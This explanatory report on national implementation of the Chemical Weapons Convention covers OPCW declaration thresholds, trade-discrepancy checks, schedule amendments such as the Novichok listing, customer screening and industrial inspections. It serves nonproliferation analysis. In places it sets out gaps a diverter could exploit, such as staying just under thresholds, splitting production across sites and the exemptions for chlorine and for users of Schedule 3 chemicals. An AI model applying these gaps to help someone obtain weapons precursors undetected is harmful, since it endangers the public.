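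A chairperson and eight directors run the Indian authority. The directors come from the authority itself and from the ministries or agencies that deal with the environment, internal security, disaster management, agriculture, pharmaceuticals, chemicals and smuggling. None comes from the foreign ministry. The authority is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the whole government, and this makes it easier to get these departments to cooperate.

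The Cabinet Secretariat, Government of India's *Distribution of funds (B.E 2026-27) amongst various wings of Cabinet Secretariat* (2026) gives India's authority 131.65 million rupees, or less than $2 million. Of this, 100 million is for international cooperation with the OPCW, probably India's membership contribution, which leaves about 32 million for travel, rent, equipment and other expenses. The authority's column shows no salaries, so the Secretariat presumably pays its staff from the main budget. Staffing is also a constraint. NACWC's *What's New* page advertises four vacant posts for technical officers, with a closing date of 30 December 2026. The authority plans to fill them with officials on loan or on short-term contracts, who may leave at about the time they have learned the job.

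### Why the United States was almost three years late

The American delay began in Congress. The Senate passed an implementing bill in May 1997, within weeks of approving the treaty. The House of Representatives then combined it with sanctions on foreign companies that had helped Iran's missile programme, and President Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998 because of the sanctions. The implementing act became law in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. By then the first declarations from American industry were more than a year overdue.

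In June 1999 Clinton issued an executive order telling government agencies to write the regulations that would apply the act to companies. The Commerce Department published a draft in July, took comments in August and issued the final rules on 30 December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, written soon afterwards, blames "bureaucratic wrangling between U.S. agencies" for part of the delay and describes the whole period as technical non-compliance with the treaty.

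Congress and the veto took up about 18 of the 32 months between the treaty's entry into force and the final rules. Another eight passed before the executive order, and the regulations then took only six. Each step depended on the one before it, though the work was not especially difficult. The State Department could not declare figures that the Commerce Department had not collected, and Commerce could not demand them without regulations. The delay affected only the part of the treaty that depended on private companies. OPCW inspectors were already working at American chemical weapons depots, because the government owned those sites and did not need a new law to open them.

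Companies had until 30 March 2000 to send Commerce their first declarations. The government planned to forward those on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants by 28 April, nearly three years after the treaty took effect, and to send the rest later. The first inspections of American commercial plants followed in 2000.

Because of the delay, the OPCW could not inspect American plants in 1999 as it had expected, and it moved some of those inspections to other states. Their governments resented this because their companies were receiving more inspectors than their American competitors. The complaint was serious because the chemical industry had come to support the treaty partly on the promise that the burden would be spread evenly.

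Friction over inspections continued under the new rules. The Arms Control Association reported that the Commerce Department, short of money and staff, planned to host far fewer industrial inspections than the OPCW wanted. The department would accept only one team at a time and would not support two industrial inspections within a week of each other, citing the need to protect business secrets. A shortage of escorts could therefore still slow the inspectors down, even though the United States now had a law, regulations and two capable departments.

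### How the gap in national laws narrowed

Many smaller countries had no law to implement the convention. In October 2003 the OPCW's members adopted an action plan on Article VII, the part of the treaty that requires national laws and authorities. They asked each state that lacked the necessary legislation to set dates for the remaining steps and to finish by the members' annual conference in November 2005. They also asked for the full text of each law, which made it harder for a government to overstate what its parliament had passed. The plan carried no penalty for missing the deadline, and many states missed it. The members took further decisions in 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2009. In the 2009 decision, they asked the Technical Secretariat for the yearly reports it still produces.

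The current series of figures starts in 2013, when the members replaced criteria that they considered obsolete with the list of initial measures.

| States Parties with | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some implementing law | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| A law covering all initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| A law covering only some of them | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No law reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| Text of at least some measures sent to the OPCW | 130 | 157 | 159 |

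The number of states with complete laws rose by 23 in twelve years, or about two a year. At that rate, the 63 states still without complete laws would need more than three decades to pass them. All 23 States Parties in Eastern Europe have complete laws, as do 26 of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states, but more than half of the 52 in Africa do not. Most of the states without a law have little chemical industry. Libya is an exception that should worry the other members. It built the Rabta plant, later declared a chemical weapons stockpile, and is still listed as having no legislation.

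Of the 27 states without a law, 25 have told the OPCW that they are working on one. According to the OPCW, bills stall because governments have more urgent business, because elections bring in ministers who have never heard of the treaty, or because the official following the bill has changed jobs. Some countries also lack lawyers with the right expertise. Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their earlier drafts and plan to start again.

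The OPCW aims its help at these obstacles. Between August 2024 and July 2025 its lawyers commented on legislation from six states and went through the texts of Namibia and of Sao Tome and Principe clause by clause with officials from each country. In April 2025 representatives of 23 African states used role-play to practise arguing for a law. Another programme brings influential politicians to The Hague when a bill is nearly ready. The visitors in July 2025 were from the Marshall Islands and included three members of parliament, who may be able to help a bill more than further legal advice would.

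Experienced national authorities also act as mentors. During the same year, India's authority exchanged visits with Kenya's, Malaysia's with Sri Lanka's, and the United States' with Guatemala's. The OPCW expects these visits to lead to noticeable progress, and it says its tailored approach has had a favourable effect on national laws. The steady rise in the table is consistent with that view, but it does not show how many of the states would have passed a law without help.

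### Authorities that exist only on paper

Nearly all of these figures come from governments' own reports. In March 2025 the OPCW asked every member for an update, and 136 replied. If a state did not answer, the OPCW generally left its earlier status unchanged. The entry for Equatorial Guinea still lists a draft law under development, although the information dates from 2007. Kiribati and Niue count as having complete laws based on updates from 2010.

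In their 2025 replies, some states described less legislation than they had reported before. The OPCW attributes this partly to poor record-keeping, and some national authorities admit that they have no full overview of their country's laws because other ministries do not always tell them about changes. The number of states that the OPCW listed as having full rules for initial declarations of industrial facilities fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. The 2013 figure cannot have been a count of laws, because only 142 states had any implementing law at the time. An online system now shows officials what their country reported in previous years, which makes such contradictions easier to catch, but only 40 per cent of the 2025 replies came through it.

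The number of national authorities is the least informative count of all. Of 193 states, 192 have one, including 26 of the 27 that have no law. Only nine of those 27 answered the OPCW's letter, even though answering letters from the OPCW is the one task that the treaty itself gives a national authority. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) treats the law and the national authority as a baseline, to which a state must add practical work on security, trade and industry. Better signs that an authority works are whether it files on time, answers questions, knows its companies and has someone available when inspectors arrive.

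Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria had a national authority that dealt with the OPCW for years while the country's declaration remained incomplete. After Assad's fall in December 2024, the new government re-established the authority, a step the UK Government welcomed at the OPCW's conference in 2025. The OPCW (2026) reported that on 15 January 2026 the new authority handed over 34 sealed boxes in Damascus containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. Syria had no implementing law when the OPCW last counted, in July 2025, so the authority was cooperating before parliament had given it any powers over companies.

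## Deciding which firms must declare and checking what they report

Once a law gives a national authority its powers, the authority has to work out which companies the law covers. Under the Convention, this depends mainly on weight. A site that makes more than a set amount of a chemical in a year must declare it, and a site that exceeds a second, usually higher, amount is open to routine inspection.

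### The thresholds

The amounts are in the treaty's Verification Annex, the technical part that governs declarations and inspections. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site has the full text on its pages *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*.

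| Category | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above | Mixtures exempt up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection against chemical weapons | Any declared production facility | No exemption |
| Schedule 2A* (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 1% |
| Schedule 2A (other toxic chemicals) | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 1% |
| Schedule 2B (precursors) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 30% |
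| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 30% |
| OCPF: all unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | No exemption |
| OCPF: one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | No exemption |

The rules also differ in which activities count. For Schedule 2, a site must declare if it produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold in any of the previous three years, or expects to do so in the next one. For Schedule 3, only production counts, whether in the past year or expected in the next. For other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), only the past year's production counts, and sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt, which leaves out most oil refineries.

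Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine have a lower threshold because they occur in the best-known chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that works with these elements has some of the equipment and experience a weapons maker would need. The lower threshold adds few sites. Of the 4,617 OCPFs listed by the OPCW at the end of 2024, only 176 were too small to inspect.

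The treaty generally exempts products with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical from declaration, unless someone could easily recover the chemical and the total weight would pose a risk. The treaty sets no percentages, but the member states later agreed on them. The table uses the ones that *Declarations*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives to Indian companies. Under this rule, a printer who buys ink containing 25 per cent thiodiglycol has nothing to declare. None of these exemptions covers past weapons work, so a state joining the treaty must declare every plant that has made any amount of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946.

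### Why quantity stands in for risk

Governments want to know whether a plant could contribute to a weapons programme, but they cannot learn that from a form the company fills in. They use the weight of chemicals as a practical substitute, much as some AI rules rely on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies already weigh their products for their accounts, and inspectors can compare the figures with invoices and stocks. A weight threshold also leaves little room for argument, because a firm that made 1,100 kilograms of thiodiglycol must declare it, however trustworthy the firm is.

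The treaty sets lower declaration thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. The threshold for phosgene is 30,000 times the threshold for BZ. This approach suits a treaty aimed mainly at armies, which would need many tonnes of an agent. A government could hardly build a stockpile of thousands of tonnes from plants that each stayed below the thresholds.

Weight is a much poorer guide to the risk of terrorism, because a very small amount of a chemical can be enough for an attack. The men who attacked Sergei Skripal in Salisbury carried their Novichok in a fake perfume bottle. A firm can make just under a tonne of thiodiglycol every year without declaring its site, and that is enough to make about the same weight of mustard gas.

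Weight also does not measure what a plant could make. A fertiliser works that makes thousands of tonnes of urea must declare. A contract manufacturer that makes 150 tonnes a year of assorted drug ingredients may have nothing to declare, although its equipment is designed for quick changes of product and would be far easier to convert to making nerve agents. In 2024 the member states held consultations on very potent drug ingredients and on production by enzymes or living cells. The treaty's rule for unlisted chemicals applies to those "produced by synthesis", and states could disagree about whether that includes fermentation.

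Firms do not have to declare some dangerous chemicals, however much they make. The OCPF rules cover "discrete organic chemicals", a term the treaty limits to carbon compounds, according to the definitions reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Chlorine contains no carbon, so a chlorine plant has nothing to declare, even though Syrian government forces used chlorine as a weapon.

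The Schedule 3 rules also exclude firms that only use the chemicals. Triethanolamine, for example, is an ingredient in creams but can also be used to make nitrogen mustard gas. A cosmetics company that buys 500 tonnes of it files no plant declaration. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals report their output only in ranges, one of which runs from 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. A plant in the middle of that range could divert thousands of tonnes and still report the same range.

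National totals partly cover firms that fall below the thresholds for declaring a plant. Each state must report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical the whole country produced, imported and exported, with the trade broken down by partner country. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it must also report how much the country processed and consumed. An authority needs figures from firms below the thresholds to calculate these totals properly, so Britain collects data on scheduled chemicals with no minimum quantity. In 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 253 organisations reported activities below the thresholds, while nine made declarations for Schedule 2 plants and none did for Schedule 3.

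### A firm that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol

Suppose a company in a State Party decided in mid-2025 to make 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026. Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, so the site must declare production above 1 tonne and is open to inspection above 10 tonnes.

The first form is a forecast of how much the company will make in 2026 and in which months. The state had to send its Schedule 2 forecasts to the OPCW by 1 November 2025, 60 days before the year began, so the company had to give its figures to the national authority before then. If the company had made its decision in December, the state would have had to declare the new activity at least five days before production started.

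The second form reports what actually happened in 2026, and the state must send it by 31 March 2027. The company gives its name and address, the building where it makes the thiodiglycol, the plant's capacity, and whether the equipment also makes other products. It states the exact amount it produced and where the chemical went. In this example, it used 3 tonnes on site, sold 5 tonnes to an ink maker in the same country and exported 4 tonnes to another State Party. It must also describe the products made on site, the type of domestic buyer and the country of destination.

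The ink maker must also file its own declaration, because mixing thiodiglycol into ink counts as processing a Schedule 2 precursor and it processed more than one tonne. Its total of 5 tonnes is too small for routine inspection.

Under the treaty, the producer can expect a first inspection within a year of first declaring production. After that, the OPCW decides how often to return according to the risk. If the company made only 8 tonnes in 2027 and in each later year, it would still be open to inspection until the end of 2029, because the 12 tonnes from 2026 would fall within the previous three years. This makes it harder to escape inspection by making a large batch in one year and little in the next.

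The company would not entirely escape by dividing the work among small sites either. Thirteen sites making 900 kilograms each would all fall below the plant threshold. But their combined output would belong in the national total, and a country that reported almost 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol without declaring any plants would invite questions. This check works only if the authority collects figures from small producers.

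### Finding firms that do not know they are covered

All of this depends on the company knowing that the rules apply to it. An ink maker may not think of itself as part of the chemical industry, and its staff may know thiodiglycol only by a supplier's trade name. The *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention warn that some entries in Schedule 2 are families of related chemicals. A manufacturer of flame retardants may not find its product's name on the list, even though the product belongs to one of those families.

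Australia's authority surveyed more than 3,000 organisations to find those with relevant activities, and identified about 150. The survey put a small burden on many firms that had nothing to report, but writing only to well-known chemical producers would probably have missed many of the 150. The authority also needed a legal power to demand answers, since a company that has never heard of the treaty has little reason to reply to a voluntary questionnaire.

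An authority can narrow the search with records that other parts of government already hold. Customs data show who imports scheduled chemicals, and factory safety and pollution permits show who stores or makes large amounts of them. Large producers also know who buys from them. India requires declarations from traders who import or export Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals but do not make them, which helps the authority trace the chemicals to their users. A state that has trouble compiling its list of OCPFs can ask the OPCW's Technical Secretariat for help.

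Authorities must keep searching for firms that have to declare, because companies open, close and change products. Britain had 153 sites declaring unlisted organic chemicals in 1998 and 66 in 2025, while India's total rose from 360 in 2007 to 602 in 2023. If they had relied on their original lists, the British authority would now be writing to many closed plants and the Indian authority would be missing hundreds of new ones.

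Trade figures from other countries can also lead an authority to an undeclared firm. If Germany reports exporting 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a country that has no record of the import, someone there has probably failed to declare it.

### From the company's form to The Hague

A national authority does most of its work after companies submit their forms and before the state makes its declaration. Britain's authority runs a secure online database for declaring organisations, and American companies file through a government website. Each authority then has to check for gaps and mistakes before it adds up the figures.

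Simple checks can catch many mistakes. The registry number on the form should match the chemical's name, and a figure a thousand times larger than last year's probably means someone entered kilograms as tonnes. In the thiodiglycol example, the amounts used, sold and exported should add up to 12 tonnes, apart from any change in stock. Officials can also compare the export figure with licences and customs records. Inspectors find other mistakes only when they visit the plant.

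The national authority usually prepares the final declaration with the Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS), software that the OPCW released in 2020 to replace an older program. The authority can then send the declaration through the Secure Information Exchange (SIX), an encrypted channel that opened in 2014. A state that does not use SIX must have an official deliver confidential declarations to the OPCW by hand. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) still gives detailed instructions for paper declarations, including not to use red paper, because the OPCW has to scan the pages. If a state submits paper and electronic versions that differ, the paper version counts.

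Electronic filing has spread slowly. By the end of May 2025, 93 states had reported on 2024, but only 43 of them had used SIX. The OPCW did not release a new version of EDIS in 2024, partly because few states had asked for new features. Its database for industry declarations was also out of date, and the replacement, due at the end of 2026, was about 40 per cent complete at the end of 2024. Until every state files electronically, OPCW staff have to handle some declarations in other formats, which takes extra time and can introduce more errors.

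The OPCW works from the previous year's list until the new one arrives, so a plant that fell below the inspection threshold in 2026 could still receive inspectors in early 2027. On its *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks American OCPFs in this position to submit a special form by 14 December 2026, so that the OPCW can take them off its list before the full declaration in March.

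### Late and missing declarations

In 2024, 102 states submitted declarations of past activities, and 76 of them met the deadline. The number that met the deadline was again 76 in 2025 and fell to 72 in 2026, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). These totals include a few states that voluntarily reported having nothing to declare. They also slightly overstate punctuality, because the OPCW counts a state as on time if it submits at least part of its declaration by the deadline.

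Most states that miss the deadline file soon after it. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counted 14 states with declarable activities that had missed the March 2025 deadline but filed by the end of May. Ten of them were no more than 30 days late, and Belgium was one day late. Kuwait, however, submitted its figures for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Eight states that had declared activities for 2023 had sent nothing for 2024 when the OPCW wrote to ask whether they had anything to declare. Tonga had not yet made its first declaration.

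A shortage of money or expertise cannot explain all the late declarations. Denmark, Ireland and Singapore, which are rich and have substantial chemical or pharmaceutical industries, missed the deadline in both 2025 and 2026. States are more punctual with forecasts, which fewer of them have to file. For 2026, only three of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities and two of the 41 that filed for Schedule 2 and 3 sites sent their forecasts late. Forecasts require less information, since they contain no trade figures and do not cover OCPFs.

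The OPCW responds to late declarations mainly with reminders and offers of help. In January 2025 it wrote to every member about the coming deadline. Since 2007 the Executive Council has also asked states to explain in advance if they expect to be late, but only Denmark did so in 2025, and only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did in 2026. Punctuality has improved since the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, but about a quarter of the states that file still file late.

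Late declarations do little damage to the OPCW's list of sites. In 2024, states updated the entries for 99.5 per cent of declarable OCPFs, and the largest chemical producers, including China, the United States, Germany, India and Japan, usually file on time. Late declarations do more harm to the OPCW's checks on trade, because an exporting country's figures are of little use until the importing country has sent its own.

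### Why importers' and exporters' figures disagree

When a scheduled chemical crosses a border between two States Parties, both states should report the transfer. The Technical Secretariat compares the two reports and calls any mismatch a transfer discrepancy. In principle this is one of the system's best checks, because a government that wanted to hide an import would need the exporting country to hide it too.

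States declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in the figures for 567 of those 807 transfers (70 per cent), involving 89 states.

One cause was that governments did not agree on what counted as an import or an export. If a German company ships a chemical to Brazil through Rotterdam, Germany might record an export to the Netherlands, the Netherlands might record nothing because the goods only passed through, and Brazil might record an import from either country. According to a World Trade Organization guide to export rules, the OPCW's members have adopted decisions on how to apply the treaty's trade provisions. One of these, from 2008, defined both terms as physical movement across a border and excluded transit. But a national authority can apply the definition only if its traders and customs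 officers record shipments in the same way.

Timing and units cause further mismatches. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January counts toward different years in the two countries' declarations. One company may report the weight of a whole mixture while its customer reports only the weight of the scheduled chemical in it. Since 2022 the OPCW's forms have also allowed states to report national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals in thousands of tonnes, which is convenient for large producers but adds another unit that officials could confuse.

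Many importing countries send no figures. In declarations for 2023, states named 124 countries as trading in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states filed declarations in 2024. At least 22 states therefore appeared in the records only because their trading partners had named them. Some may have imported too little to have to declare it, and others have no law requiring traders to report.

These causes affect honest trade every day, so a mismatch seldom means that someone has diverted a chemical to weapons. Most of the tonnage consists of chemicals with large civilian markets, and a careful smuggler would try to make the paperwork agree. To resolve a discrepancy, the two authorities ask their companies for invoices and shipping documents, and one of them usually has to correct a figure. This takes time because the companies' figures are confidential, and the authorities and the OPCW cannot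 discuss them by ordinary email.

But a real diversion could look much like a clerical error. In the late 1980s, thiodiglycol made by the American company Alcolac reached Iran, then at war with Iraq, after the exporters had named other countries as the destination. Under today's rules, the United States would report an export, the supposed buyer's country would report no import, and the OPCW would record a discrepancy, one of more than 500 that year. An official who has traced the last fifty discrepancies to clerical errors has little reason to treat the next one as urgent, and a small authority may not have time to investigate them all.

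The check also comes late, so it is better at exposing weak national reporting than at stopping a particular shipment. A state has until the end of March 2024 to report a shipment made in January 2023, and the comparison can start only after that. By then the buyer has had more than a year to use the chemical. Matching figures do not rule out diversion either, because an importer can declare a purchase accurately and misuse the chemical afterwards.

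States can report trade accurately when there are fewer shipments and stricter rules, as with Schedule 1 chemicals. The exporting and importing governments must both notify the OPCW before each transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, and their declarations matched for 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023. Requiring advance notice for every shipment of Schedule 3 chemicals would be a far greater burden, since these shipments total hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, but it might be justified for a few very large exporters or for the most useful precursors.

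Members are trying to reduce discrepancies through training. At the national authorities' annual meeting in November 2024, 200 participants from 128 states discussed how to resolve them and how customs services could help (OPCW, 2025). In its account of that year's discrepancies, the OPCW does not say how many were resolved, so it is hard to tell whether this work is succeeding.

### How a chemical joins the lists

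The schedules date from the early 1990s, and the treaty allows them to be changed more quickly than its main text. A government sends a proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it with an assessment. The Executive Council then makes a recommendation, which stands unless a state objects within 90 days, in which case the Conference decides. Any approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

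No proposal to change the Convention's schedules of chemicals succeeded until 2019. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, but descriptions of them had been public for years before the Salisbury attack in March 2018. Governments had avoided discussing them, partly because listing a chemical means publishing its structure. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, then proposed its own list.

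The Conference adopted versions of both proposals on 27 November 2019. Together they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. One family on the Russian list consisted of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent. The new entries took effect about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. This was fast for a treaty with 193 members, but too late to help with the case that prompted the change.

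Novichok weapons were already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but listing the chemicals brought them under the rules on licences, declarations, transfers and inspections. This placed very little burden on companies because the chemicals have almost no commercial use. Adding a widely traded precursor would be harder because producers in many countries would face new forms and possibly inspections, which would give their governments a reason to object. The Novichok case therefore shows that members can agree to list a pure weapons agent after a notorious attack, but it is weak evidence that they could keep the lists of dual-use chemicals up to date.

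### Checking customers

Declarations describe what companies have done or plan to do. To prevent misuse, someone has to check the buyer before the chemical is shipped, and usually only the seller can do that.

The treaty requires this kind of check in one case. Before a company exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a state outside the Convention, its government must obtain a certificate from the receiving state. In it, that state names the end users, lists the quantities and intended uses, and promises that nobody will use the chemical for weapons or pass it on to another country. The certificate's reliability depends on the government that signs it. Seven States Parties reported such exports for 2023, involving four chemicals and three non-member states.

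National authorities also ask companies to monitor their own compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a handbook for chemical companies that want to set up a compliance programme, with advice on record-keeping and written commitments from management. Such a programme can help a company notice that a new product is on one of the Convention's schedules before the authority does.

In November 2026, the OPCW launched the *Indicative Guidelines on Know Your Customer (KYC) in the Chemical Supply Chain* at a side event during its annual conference. The term "know your customer" comes from banking, where the law requires banks to establish who their clients are. The guidelines are meant to help companies recognise risky buyers and suspicious orders, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). They cover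 chemicals that criminals could use for drugs and explosives as well as for chemical weapons. The OPCW was concerned that long supply chains and online sales had made it harder to see who was buying.

At a workshop in Nairobi in February 2025, held as part of the work on the guidelines, the senior Kenyan security official Raymond Omollo argued that governments need to understand the whole chain from producer to carrier to final product (OPCW, *Strengthening chemical security*, 2025). Kenya has little to declare as a producer, but chemicals pass through its ports and markets, and the thresholds for plants do little to control that trade.

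Customer checks could cover some of what the thresholds miss. A sales clerk can question an order for 50 kilograms of a precursor, which is far too little to trigger a plant declaration, or an order for a chemical that is on none of the schedules. Warning signs might include a buyer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, offers to pay cash well above the usual price, or wants delivery to a private address.

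The guidelines are not binding, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty unless its country's law requires similar checks. Large producers already screen many of their customers to comply with export controls and protect their reputations. Small distributors and online sellers have fewer staff and more to lose from turning away an order. Someone seeking a small amount of a precursor would also be most likely to approach them.

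## Choosing sites and hosting international inspectors

The OPCW also uses the declarations it receives each spring to identify the sites it may inspect. In 2024 its inspectors visited only about one in 25 of the industrial sites open to them. The treaty sets out how the Technical Secretariat must choose which sites to inspect.

### Risk for Schedule 2, a weighted draw for the rest

The Secretariat chooses which Schedule 2 plants to inspect based on risk. The treaty's Verification Annex requires it to consider the chemical, the characteristics of the plant, what the firm does there and what earlier inspections found. A plant that makes a direct precursor of mustard gas, in equipment that staff can easily switch to other products, should get more frequent inspections than one that blends a flame retardant. The Secretariat must also make the timing of its visits unpredictable. It also uses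 risk to plan visits to the few Schedule 1 facilities.

For Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), the treaty prescribes a weighted random draw, in which some sites are more likely to be selected than others. The weighting takes into account a fair geographical spread of inspections and what the Secretariat knows about each site and its activities. For OCPFs, it also takes into account proposals from member states, but the members argued for years about how governments should make these proposals.

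Earlier inspections also affect the Secretariat's draw of Schedule 3 and OCPF sites. Many large sites fall into more than one category, and a site inspected under the rules for one category counts as previously inspected in this draw. According to the OPCW, such a site should therefore be selected less often.

Random selection suits these categories because the OPCW knows little about most of the sites. An OCPF's declaration gives its name, location and main activities, the approximate number of plants on the site and a broad range for their output, which is too little to rank 4,441 sites by danger. Random selection also prevents a government that plans to cheat from finding a type of inspectable site that inspectors never visit. However, it sends inspectors to some plants that make one bulk product in equipment that can't easily be used for anything else.

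### The limit for each state

The treaty also limits how many Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a state must accept in a calendar year. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the sites the state has declared in the two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 100 such sites has to accept at most eight inspections, and a state with 340 or more has to accept at most 20.

| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5 per cent | Most inspections in a year | Shortest average gap between visits to a site |
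|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 17 years |
| 600 | 33 | 20 | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 50 years |

The number of OCPFs in India grew from 360 in 2007 to 602 in 2023, but the OPCW did not gain the right to any more inspections. The shortest possible average gap between visits to an Indian site therefore rose from about 18 years to about 30.

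China declares more of these sites than any other member, and far more than the number at which the limit stops rising. If it had 1,000 sites, for example, the OPCW could visit each only once every 50 years on average. It could visit a plant in a country with 100 sites four times as often. Each new Chinese plant also slightly lowers the chance of inspection for the others.

The ceiling protects large producers from constant inspection, but it makes random inspection weakest in the countries with the most equipment that could be converted to weapons production. Schedule 2 and challenge inspections do not count towards the limit, so the OPCW can still inspect the more sensitive Chinese plants as often as their risk justifies. Across the whole system, money limits inspections more than the ceiling does. The 147 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in 2024 could have brought only seven states up to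 20 each. If the members abolished the ceiling without paying for more inspections, every additional visit to China would mean one fewer somewhere else.

### One inspection from notice to final report

The notice given and the length of the inspection depend on the site's category. The Verification Annex sets these times for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, and the Schedule 1 notice periods below come from US regulations.

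| Category | Notice | Longest visit | Most visits to one site in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 72 hours for the first visit, 24 hours for later ones | Set in the facility's agreement with the OPCW | No fixed number |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
| OCPF | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

Suppose the Secretariat decides to make its first visit to the company that produced 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026. On a Monday morning it sends the national authority a notice with the name of the site, the type of inspection, the inspectors' names and the time and place of their arrival in the country. The authority has one hour to acknowledge the notice. The inspectors may arrive at the factory on Wednesday morning.

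In those two days the authority warns the company, assigns escorts, arranges transport and interpreters, and tells customs to expect the team's equipment. In the United States, officials also ask for the owner's consent and must obtain a warrant if the owner refuses. The company calls in the people who know the process, finds the records that support its declaration and prepares a room for the inspectors. The government can no longer object to a particular inspector, because the OPCW gives its members the names of its inspectors in advance and a state must reject any it does not want before it receives a notice.

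Officials meet the team at the airport and may check that it has brought only approved equipment. They must help it reach the plant within 12 hours of landing, and they stay with it until it leaves the country. Their duty to ensure that the company gives the access the state has promised can conflict with their duty to keep the inspectors within the treaty's limits, including the rules on managed access, which let a site protect its secrets.

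The visit begins with a briefing of no more than three hours. The company's staff, not the officials, describe the site using maps, explain what each unit makes and go through the safety rules. The inspectors use the briefing to plan where to go and whom to ask.

On the tour, inspectors follow the chemical through the plant, looking at where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reactors, the outside of the reactors, the control equipment, the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They check whether the equipment matches the declared capacity and whether any of it is suited only to making a much more poisonous product. They can interview employees with officials present, and can ask the plant to take photographs.

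The inspectors check whether the quantities add up by comparing the amounts that the company declared as used, sold and exported with batch sheets, stock records and delivery notes. They also compare the output with the raw materials the company bought. If it declared 12 tonnes of output but bought enough raw material for 15, someone has to account for the other three. The explanation might be a poor yield, a spoiled batch or a false declaration.

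An inspection of an OCPF is less thorough than one of a Schedule 2 plant, where inspectors have to confirm the declared quantities, check that nobody has diverted the chemical and make sure that the plant is not making anything on Schedule 1. At an OCPF, they aim in particular to establish that there is no Schedule 1 production, and they see records only when the host agrees that this would help. They therefore rely mostly on the briefing and the tour, which is one reason 24 hours is usually enough.

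Inspectors may also ask for samples, within limits that protect the company's secrets. A plant employee normally takes the sample while an inspector watches, and the host can keep a duplicate. Where possible, the team analyses it on site by separating the mixture and comparing each component with a reference library. At the end of 2024 the OPCW library held mass spectra, which serve as chemical fingerprints, for 4,711 substances. If the result is unclear, the treaty provides for analysis elsewhere, in laboratories that have passed the OPCW's tests. Thirty laboratories in 25 countries had this status for environmental samples.

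Before leaving, the inspectors meet with the national authority and the company to present their preliminary findings in writing and discuss anything unclear. The team leader signs the document, and the state's representative countersigns, which confirms only that the state has seen it. The meeting must end within 24 hours after the inspection ends. It is the company's best chance to correct a misunderstanding while everyone still has the records in front of them.

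The inspectors then have 10 days to write the final report, which they send to the inspected state for comments. The report and the comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If the report contains "uncertainties", the treaty's word for doubts the inspectors could not resolve, the Director-General asks the state to explain. If the explanation does not resolve these doubts, the matter goes to the Executive Council.

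### How preparation goes wrong

Many of the possible problems are mundane. A notice that arrives before a public holiday may sit unread, and the notice period includes weekends. The company's contact may have left since the last declaration. The plant may keep its sales records at a head office in another country, or the only engineer who understands the process may be on leave. Customs officers who have not heard of the inspection may hold up the team's instruments. A small authority that has never received inspectors is especially vulnerable to these problems, because nobody on its staff has seen what inspectors ask for.

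Other failures begin months earlier, when a company fills in its form. In 2024 the OPCW sent teams to three OCPFs that turned out not to be subject to inspection, because their declarations were wrong. At the average rate for OCPFs, three such trips would use about 25 inspector-days (one inspector-day is one day's work by one inspector). If the error were equally common among all 4,441 listed sites, roughly a hundred would not belong on the list, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. An authority that phoned each company to confirm its figures before declaring them would catch many of these mistakes with less effort than the OPCW can.

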